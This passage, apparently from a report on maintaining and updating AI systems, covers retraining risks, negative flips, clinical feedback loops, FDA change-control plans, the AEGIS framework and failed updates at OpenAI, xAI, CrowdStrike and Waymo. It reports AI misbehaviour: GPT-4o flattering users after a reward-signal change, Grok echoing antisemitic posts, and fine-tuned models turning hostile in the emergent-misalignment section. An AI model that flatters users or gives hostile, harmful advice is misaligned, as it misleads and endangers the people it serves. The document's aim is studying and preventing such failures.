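One cause was that employers reported wages by the quarter and the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. An electrician who earned about $9,400 before he lost his job therefore appeared to have earned more than $700 a week while claiming benefits. Averaged wages played a part in 72% of the reversals by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

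The penalties continued during the review. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend collections within 45 days. Bridge Magazine found that in early February the agency was still taking about $200 a week from the pay of a Ford worker who said he had never learned what he had done wrong.

The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, but that couldn't restore the homes some people had lost. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Attorney General, 2024) reports that the state agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million and that a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) says about 3,000 people were to share it. That averages at most about $6,700 each, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic decisions. Some of those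 falsely accused were still failing credit checks.

### Conditions for return

An organisation should set the conditions for restoring the system before a backlog builds pressure to bring it back. At a minimum, someone should find the cause of the failure and show that the repaired system handles the cases it got wrong. The system should then pass a new trial in shadow mode and restart with a small share of the work, while the staff who covered for it remain available.

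Adding a human reviewer is not enough. Michigan's investigators had reviewed more than 22,000 of the accusations the computer generated, and the agency still had to reverse 44% of them. Those cases may have been harder than the rest, but anyone proposing to bring back a failed system with a human reviewer should first measure how many of its errors the reviewer catches.

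## What retraining changes, and how changes are controlled

After a repair or a routine update, a system may fail on cases that the old version handled well. An organisation therefore has to work out which earlier results still apply, and then compare the two versions before it relies on the new one.

### Four kinds of change

*Full retraining* rebuilds the model from a revised dataset. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a small new dataset, such as a few thousand of a call centre's own recordings. A *change of instructions* alters the written directions the model receives with each case but leaves the model itself unchanged. In a *silent replacement*, the supplier puts a different model behind the same product name without telling the customer.

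| Change | What earlier results still show | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The standard that the new version has to match | Performance on every type of case |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do beforehand | Those abilities, as well as the new task |
| Change of instructions | How separate parts work, such as speech recognition | Every decision the instructions could affect |
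| Silent replacement | How the service performed before the switch, if anyone knows the date | Everything, including the operating limits |

The centre's knowledge of its own callers, phone links and staff survives all of these changes, and so do its test recordings.

Even retraining a model on the same data doesn't produce an exact copy. The developers of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, could not take their trained model out of the secure environment where they built it, because it might have leaked patient data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the team retrained the model elsewhere. The inputs were identical, but the software and the way the data was split differed, so the team could not reproduce the training exactly. They compared the new model's accuracy and risk estimates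 with the original's.

Even a one-sentence change to a system's instructions can cause harm. If a call centre instructs its software to keep calls short, the software may drop the question that would have revealed an emergency. Such changes are easy to reverse if somebody has kept the old text.

Silent replacement, which the Australian infrastructure managers complained about, is the hardest change to manage because nobody knows when to test. A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version and give notice of any change. The customer can also run the same few hundred recordings through the system every night and look for unusual differences in the answers.

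### Losing earlier abilities

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on the training examples. Many abilities depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one ability can weaken another. If a call centre fine-tunes its model only on recordings from a recent flood, and none of the callers whisper, the model gets better at flood calls but may gradually lose much of its ability to understand people who whisper, because nothing in the training corrects that loss. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

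Keeping the old examples in the training data helps, but it may not prevent a decline. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained software that outlines brain tumours on scans. They began with scans of patients who had already had treatment, then added batches of scans taken before surgery while keeping the earlier scans. They scored each version by how well its outline overlapped with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

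The score on 200 post-treatment patients set aside for testing peaked at 0.742 after the first batch of pre-surgery scans, then fell to 0.698 as those scans grew to just over half of the training data. Over most of the same period, the score on incoming pre-surgery scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, so anyone who looked only at the new patients would have seen an improvement. Scores varied widely between patients, and some of the fall may be due to chance.

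### New errors in place of old ones

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose testers give both versions the same 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 930 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 96% because the new version fixes 30 errors and introduces 20 new ones (negative flips). But those 20 make up half of the new version's 40 errors, and the staff have never seen the system make them.

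Those 20 new errors could matter more than the 30 repairs. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of the errors they have learned to expect and 30% of unfamiliar ones. With the old version, they miss ten of the 50 errors. With the new version, they miss 18, of which four are familiar and 14 are unfamiliar. Although the new version is more accurate, more errors reach the public until supervisors learn to expect the new ones.

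People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate update can make the person and system perform worse together if the system now makes mistakes where the person had learned to trust it. One inexpensive precaution is to have supervisors study the negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, before the release.

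The improvement itself is also uncertain. A *McNemar test* uses only the 50 cases on which exactly one version was right, since the other 950 can't show which is better. Two equally good versions would split those 50 at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement. Meeting the usual 5% standard would require a split of at least 33 to 17. The true change in accuracy could plausibly be between a fall of 0.4 percentage points and a rise of 2.4.

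More cases would help settle this. With 3,000 cases and the same rates, there would be 90 repairs and 60 negative flips, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The new version would then almost certainly be better on average, but it would still have introduced 60 errors.

The same version of a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the old version gets 15 of its 950 correct cases wrong when testers rerun it, most of the 20 apparent flips may not be caused by the update. Testers should therefore run each version several times and compare the number of flips between versions with the number between runs of the old version.

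### Learning from records the system has altered

Suppose a hospital model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die. Doctors treat her early and she survives. Her record now pairs dangerous signs with a good outcome. If the hospital retrains the model on many such records, the model learns to treat the signs as fairly harmless. It gives the next patient with those signs a low risk score, and his treatment may come too late.

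Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023 using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly predicted would survive, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). HealthDay reported that the researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model caught, at 90%, so the loss meant more false alarms. If a model had correctly predicted survival for 80 of every 100 survivors, a 39% loss would reduce that to 49, and false alarms would rise from 20 to 51.

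One model can also spoil the data for another. In the same simulation, a new death-prediction model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model to predict kidney injury. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths, so the death-prediction model learned from altered records. When two models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

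These losses come from a simulation, and losses in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the warnings and how well the treatment works. The researchers' main recommendation was to track which patients' care the predictions had influenced. Vaid also said the problem applies to predictive models outside health care, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

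Later work shows that the distortion can also run in the other direction. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so he doesn't receive it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model gives similar patients no chance of survival. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't expose the harm, because its predictions keep coming true.

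The opposite mistake is to retrain a good model because it seems to be failing. If doctors prevent the deaths it predicts, its warnings look like false alarms. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant. When its warnings raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

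They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the warnings prevented and adjusting the results to account for those cases. This worked in simulation, but a hospital would need a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on assumptions it can't fully test. Withholding the warnings from a random group of patients would give a more reliable answer, but this is hard to justify once staff rely on the warnings.

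A call line faces a self-confirming version of this problem. In the invented call-line example, the system misses 219 emergencies a year among about 547,500 calls. If the centre labels its training recordings by what the system decided, all 219 become examples of routine calls. They are a tiny share of the total, but all are kinds of emergency that the system already fails to recognise. The centre should label calls by what happened afterwards, which takes the same follow-up work as a good shadow trial.

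### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of these models then gave harmful advice or expressed hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to code. Similar training did not have this effect when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

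One plausible explanation is that a model can fit the examples by learning a rule about code or by shifting a general tendency, such as its willingness to harm the user, that affects many kinds of answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they compared the models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

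These experiments show why testing only the new task is inadequate. They don't show how often a routine update would have this effect, because an ordinary business would not deliberately train its software on harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect was uneven across questions, so testing a few unrelated questions might also miss it. A centre that fine-tunes its model to sound friendlier should check whether the model still transfers emergencies, respects its permissions and admits when it doesn't understand.

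### When retraining is worth the risk

Leaving a model unchanged doesn't preserve its performance either. *Validation is not enough* followed four medical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Their design, decision thresholds and intended use stayed the same, but their behaviour still shifted with operating conditions. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many medical products will decline.

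Retraining can make a model more accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, then simulated its use over the following six years. Without retraining, the model was right in 83.0% of cases on average. Retraining every six months raised this to 85.9%, or about 29 more correct predictions per 1,000 patients. Retraining every three months gave 85.7%, so updating twice as often brought no benefit. A short-staffed organisation could reasonably choose fewer updates and test each one properly.

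It should also find out why performance fell. If a new scanner saves images in the wrong format, correcting the format is safer than retraining the model to handle it. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to identify the cause first and, after any refinement, repeat every test they ran before the original launch. Medicine has little research to guide these choices. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic researchers favour building new models over maintaining existing ones.

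### How to release a new version

*Change control* is the process of deciding, testing and recording each change before it reaches live work. It begins with a fixed set of reference cases that developers never use for training and on which they test every candidate version. The developers of an AI agent built into clinicians' electronic records follow this rule. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) explains that they must test any change to the agent's design on the full set before release, whatever prompted the change.

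A fixed set of reference cases can become outdated. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how models trained on an older definition of sepsis performed erratically against the new one that international guidelines introduced in 2016. When a team has to replace some reference cases, it should run both model versions on the revised set, because otherwise it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or easier cases.

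Rare but critical cases need a separate test with its own pass mark. A thousand calls from the invented line would include only about 20 emergencies, and the new version could miss three more of them than the old one while its overall accuracy improved. Suppose the centre instead tests both versions on 900 recorded emergencies, and the old version misses 18 while the new one misses 27, with 15 negative flips and six repairs. Misses have risen by half, but a McNemar test would not establish that the new version is worse, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

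The centre should therefore require evidence that the new version is not appreciably worse. It might set the limit at a rise of half a percentage point in the miss rate, and require the whole statistical range for the change to stay within that limit. Here the range runs from roughly zero to two points, so the new version fails.

The next step is a shadow comparison, in which the old version handles live cases while the new one records what it would have done. People need to review only the cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the invented line's calls, reviewers would have 75 calls a day to check, which is about half a shift of work. This finds flips efficiently, but it can't reveal emergencies that both versions miss. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating clinical care, also puts updates through shadow mode before giving the system more autonomy.

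The new version can then take a random tenth of the cases while the old version keeps the rest. Running them side by side is better than comparing this month with last month, because the same storms and staffing problems affect both versions. On the call line, a tenth of the traffic contains only three emergencies a day, so a week at this stage will mainly expose obvious faults, such as transfers that don't connect.

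The old version has to stay ready for a rollback throughout. Testers should check that the old version can read any records the new one has written, or the rollback could fail. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a rollback plan, a documented version, a responsible person who approves it and a record of what happened.

### The FDA's change-control plans

American medical regulation has a formal version of this process. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an authorised device. But it can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

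The FDA issued its current guidance in August 2025. According to Afdideh and colleagues, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the permitted changes.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out and test them.
- The impact assessment considers their benefits and risks.

Plans are available under the FDA's main routes to market, including the one for devices similar to an existing product. The guidance itself is not legally binding.

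A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on more adult patients from the same kinds of hospital, as long as the new version matched the old one on a fixed test. It would not let the manufacturer extend the model to children. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* explains that authorisation applies to a particular use, population, type of input and operating environment, so changing any of these may require new evidence.

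This seems a sensible compromise. Reviewing every small update would discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults, while letting them change anything would make the original authorisation almost meaningless. But the guidance doesn't set numerical limits for each product. If a plan permits a two-point fall in sensitivity at every update, a manufacturer could follow it and end up with a much worse device after several years.

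Afdideh and colleagues also point out that the FDA's adverse event database is poorly suited to detecting such a decline because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, so the manufacturer has to look for it.

The EU has no equivalent plan for medical devices. Its AI Act lets suppliers document certain changes in advance and make them without a new conformity assessment, but the separate rules for medical devices still apply. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI devices on the market stay locked after approval and that each improvement requires retraining and validation.

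A call centre can use the same idea without a regulator. Its contract could let the supplier update phone numbers after a short test, require the full comparison for any retraining, and treat giving the system a new type of call or the power to hang up as a new handover.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

Abtahi also helped develop AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute and partner institutions that turns such a plan into rules a computer can apply. Afdideh and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. At each update, AEGIS determines whether the new version may go live and, separately, whether the version already in use is still safe.

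In the main test, the team used records from 20,336 intensive care patients at one hospital to build a model that identified sepsis. They set aside 4,067 patients as fixed reference cases and assessed 11 successive versions of the model. The rules in this table are checked from top to bottom, and the first one that applies determines the decision.

| Decision on the new version | Main rule in the sepsis test | What triggered it |
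|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | Sensitivity of 42.8%, after the team added 25,000 corrupted records |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version, or close to the minimum | Sensitivity of 70.2%, down from 72.3% |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored measurements have changed | A change in 41%, after adding patients from a second hospital |
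| Approve | All checks passed | Eight of the 11 versions |

The separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version does badly on newly arrived patients or if more than 90% of the measurements have changed. It went off twice. In one case, AEGIS also approved the new version, which would give the hospital a replacement. In the other, AEGIS rejected the new version, which would leave the hospital with no approved update for a model that had set off the alarm. A hospital in that position needs a different fallback, such as its own staff.

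The team designed the last five batches to produce particular decisions, so the results mostly show that the software follows its rules. It is less clear whether the rules are good. The clinical review depended on a fall of 2.1 points, which is roughly eight patients if about 8.8% of the reference patients had sepsis, as in the initial training data. When the team repeatedly resampled the reference patients, the decision was the same only 59% of the time.

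The next version had a slightly lower sensitivity, 69.7%, yet AEGIS approved it. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the alarm for the old version suspends the comparison that would otherwise have sent the new one to review. Speeding up a replacement makes some sense when the current model is failing, but this alarm came from a batch of 100 patients whose measurements the team had deliberately distorted. In a real hospital, such a batch might mean a broken data feed, and repairing the feed would be safer than relaxing the test for a new model.

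Another version had a sensitivity of 82.4%, but its specificity had fallen to 85.6% from the original 93.3%. False alarms among patients without sepsis had therefore more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.4%, an increase that a short-staffed ward would notice. AEGIS still approved this version without conditions because the rules required a specificity of only 60%.

The brain-tumour test used a stricter rule that rejected any version scoring below the last approved one. The rule stopped the final five versions, although all scored above the absolute minimum of 0.676. If it had allowed a drop of up to 0.019 at each update, all five would have passed, because each approved version would have become the standard for the next. Their small losses would have added up to 0.044. But under the strict rule, one unusually lucky score can block every later update.

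AEGIS did better at detecting a real change from one hospital to another. It flagged every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, but only 11% of batches of 200 and no batches of 100. At each batch size, it raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. A small hospital might take months to collect 500 intensive care patients. The detector also uses only the patients' measurements, so it can't directly detect a change in what the same measurements mean.

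Afdideh and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept. The thresholds are illustrative, the data are historical, and neither model is intended for patients. The sepsis model used measurements from each patient's entire stay, which a hospital would not have in time for an early warning. The team also did not measure how much human work the framework requires. Experts have to label incoming cases, investigate alarms and carry out clinical reviews, so a hospital that adopts AEGIS because it lacks staff would still need people for these tasks.

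## Cases of hurried retraining and updating

Comparing versions, releasing in stages and keeping a rollback ready all take time, and companies sometimes decide not to wait. OpenAI, xAI, Waymo and CrowdStrike have each explained publicly how one of their updates went wrong. OpenAI, Waymo and CrowdStrike don't blame a shortage of staff, but the cases are still useful to a short-staffed organisation because it would be tempted to skip the checks that failed or were missing.

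Two of the cases involve chatbots that were not used for critical operations, but a call centre that sends ambulances could make some of the same mistakes.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI updates the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot every few months. In late April 2025 it released a new version of the model GPT-4o that agreed with people far too readily, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

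The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new *reward signal* based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

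Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored test questions, had expert staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with deliberate misuse.

The trial with users could hardly have caught the model's flattery. People often prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably helped to train the model to flatter. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the reactions of other users, who were likely to have the same preference. A call centre could repeat this error by training its software to please callers and then testing it with a satisfaction survey. A caller with chest pain may be happy to hear that it is probably indigestion, even if that is wrong.

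Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, since a company that stopped for every vague doubt would rarely release anything. But staff could have tested this doubt by writing a few hundred questions to which a flattering answer would be harmful, then comparing how the old and new versions answered them. OpenAI mentions no deadline that would have prevented this.

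The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, while users complained about the chatbot's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the flawed model for about five days.

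OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so organisations whose staff used ChatGPT at work had the model replaced without notice. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

### Old instructions in Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that replies publicly to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that feeds into Grok. The update accidentally restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, which changed how Grok interpreted other people's posts, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok began to echo extremist posts. It praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy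 theories, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

It is unclear whether xAI was in a hurry or what it had tested. It said the underlying language model had not changed, so a company that retests only after retraining would not have tested this update. On a call line, a similar mistake could bring back last winter's storm script in midsummer. To catch it, testers have to run the whole system with the exact instructions the model will receive in live use, because testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

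xAI said it saw undesired responses on the morning of 8 July. It also thanked users of X for feedback that helped to identify the problem, in the apology quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so Grok probably carried on for three hours or more after xAI first noticed. The company then froze Grok's public account, although people could still use the chatbot privately, removed the old code and reorganised the system around it.

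Both companies found out within days because a great many people saw the answers and could tell they were bad. A caller may not realise that the software has treated their emergency as routine. And a line with 30 emergencies a day, like the one in the invented example, would produce little evidence over a weekend. A chatbot is also easy to stop, because its users can wait.

### A faulty file on eight million computers

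On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's software for protecting computers against hackers crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The software includes AI models, but the update was a file of conventional detection rules, so the case is a comparison rather than an example of retraining.

CrowdStrike generally has good reason to send out new rules separately from its slower software releases, because attackers keep changing their methods. But this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company doesn't describe an attack under way that the new rules would have stopped, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm.

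CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the software on the computer supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never looked for it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

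CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule in March, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st item. More tests of the same kind would also have passed. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it was based on the assumption that the computer would supply all 21 items.

CrowdStrike said it trusted the fifth update of this type partly because the first four had caused no trouble. By the method used for the call line, four clean runs can rule out only a failure rate above about 53%. These four couldn't support even that conclusion, because none of them used the broken part.

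CrowdStrike released each version of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release the rules in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 machines would have crashed instead of eight million. It has since added stages, with a wait between them, and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

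CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Just over 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). An organisation planning a rollback should therefore estimate both how quickly it can withdraw the update and how long recovery will take.

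### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, and a mistake beside a school bus could kill a child, so this case involves a critical operation. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the US road safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could move off while the stop arm was still out. The dangerous behaviour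 came from the older features that used the changed predictions, and testing the predictions alone might have shown an improvement.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo linked it to the fault only later. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Atlanta, a car had come out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, near students getting off, according to NHTSA's letter to Waymo. That incident prompted the Austin, Texas, school district to search its own bus footage for others, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

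#### The hotfix

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, one of the company's safety committees approved a *hotfix*, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule. The hotfix passed validation, according to Waymo, which installed it on the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the bus's way.

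On 20 November, Austin ISD complained in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. These five suggest that Waymo gave its assurance too early, but they don't prove that the hotfix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

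The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Stopping for more than eight hours a day would have been expensive, but Waymo might have avoided much of the danger by keeping its cars off streets around schools and bus stops during those hours.

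In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated all of them, so the recall documented the repair but changed nothing on the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a strong overall record if the comparison is fair, but an average over all driving can hide a fault that appears only near school buses.

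#### Violations after the repair

A school official told School Transportation News that he had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars. After the test, there were "another two or three violations". Such a test can show whether a car recognises different buses, but it is less likely to reproduce a busy road where other drivers are ignoring the stop sign.

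The Austin violation of 12 January 2026 happened on a road like that. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from US accident investigators, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

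The hotfix could not have prevented this violation, because the car acted correctly until it asked for help and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had fixed one cause of this kind of violation, but another remained.

In November 2026, the regulator reopened the question of whether Waymo's hotfix was adequate in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

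Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the hotfix worked. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, and schools have been open for roughly 35 weeks since then. If the hotfix had cut weekly violations by three-quarters and the number of cars had stayed the same, slightly more than half of all violations would still have come after it. A clean record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. To compare the periods before and after the hotfix properly, the regulator would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each.

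### Two quick repairs that went better

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway construction by driving between the cones that marked off the next lane. The first repair had addressed entries like those in Phoenix and did not prevent these.

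Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time it kept the restriction until it had found and dealt with the underlying causes. It began installing new software on 16 June, four weeks after the restriction, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because it helps even when the software hasn't clearly identified a construction zone.

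Suspending freeway driving first gave Waymo's engineers time to fix the construction-zone fault. The cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets until the new software was ready, and an extra week of testing would have delayed some journeys without exposing anyone to the fault. In the school bus case, by contrast, the cars kept encountering children while Waymo developed and installed the hotfix. Waymo filed its report on the construction zones only a week after freeway driving resumed, so the report is better evidence of a careful release than of a lasting repair.

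OpenAI's emergency changes to GPT-4o were a clearer success, at least by the company's own account. The new instructions took effect within hours of the decision, and the rollback was complete within about two days. The rollback was much less risky than rushing out an untested improvement, because it restored a version that millions of people had already used, so OpenAI knew roughly how it would behave.

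### Which failures recur

The table compares the five cases. "Probably" means the evidence points that way but doesn't settle it, and the last column counts only cases marked "yes".

| Failure | GPT-4o | Grok | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, freeways | CrowdStrike | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test measured the wrong thing | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | 2 |
| The fix covered only the reported cases | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No | 1 |
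| Everyone received the change at once | No | Probably | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Outsiders noticed first | No | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0 |
| Rollback was slow or incomplete | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

None of these failures clearly occurred in more than two cases, so none can be called the usual cause. CrowdStrike's outage made staged release the best-known remedy, but OpenAI tried its update on a few users first and Waymo installed its hotfix over 12 days. As on the call line, early stages mainly expose obvious faults, and they can't reveal a fault that nobody is measuring.

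An early stage of a rollout can reveal very little, as the Austin figures show. The district was recording about 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo had first updated a tenth of the cars there and the hotfix had done nothing, those cars would have averaged about 0.15 violations a week, giving them about an 86% chance of a clean first week. A company in that position needs to count near misses, such as cars that start to creep forward, or test the situation with real buses on real roads.

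Outsiders supplied evidence in all three of the AI systems' failed updates, though Grok's may be the only one where they noticed the problem before the company did. ChatGPT users complained, X users reported offensive posts, and the Austin district had footage from cameras on its buses. An organisation can make it easier for outsiders to help by giving the public a simple way to report a bad decision. It shouldn't depend on such reports, since Austin had its evidence only because the buses already carried cameras to catch human drivers.

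Fixing only the reported case may be the hardest of these failures to avoid under pressure, because reported cases are the ones that managers and regulators ask about. CrowdStrike avoided this. Besides repairing the faulty file, it checked all its other types of rule for the same mismatch and wrote new tests for every field in them. Waymo could similarly have looked in November for other reasons a stopped car might drive past a bus, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

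### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Failed updates lead to apologies, recalls and news coverage, while people rarely report updates that cause no trouble. These cases therefore show how updates can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A few of the uneventful updates are also known. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and CrowdStrike's faulty file was the fifth update of its type. Both series drew attention only because one of their updates failed, and the same companies released many other changes that neither count includes, so these cases don't show that about one in five such updates goes wrong. Estimating a failure rate requires the total number of updates, since twenty failures in the news could come from 40 updates or from 40,000.

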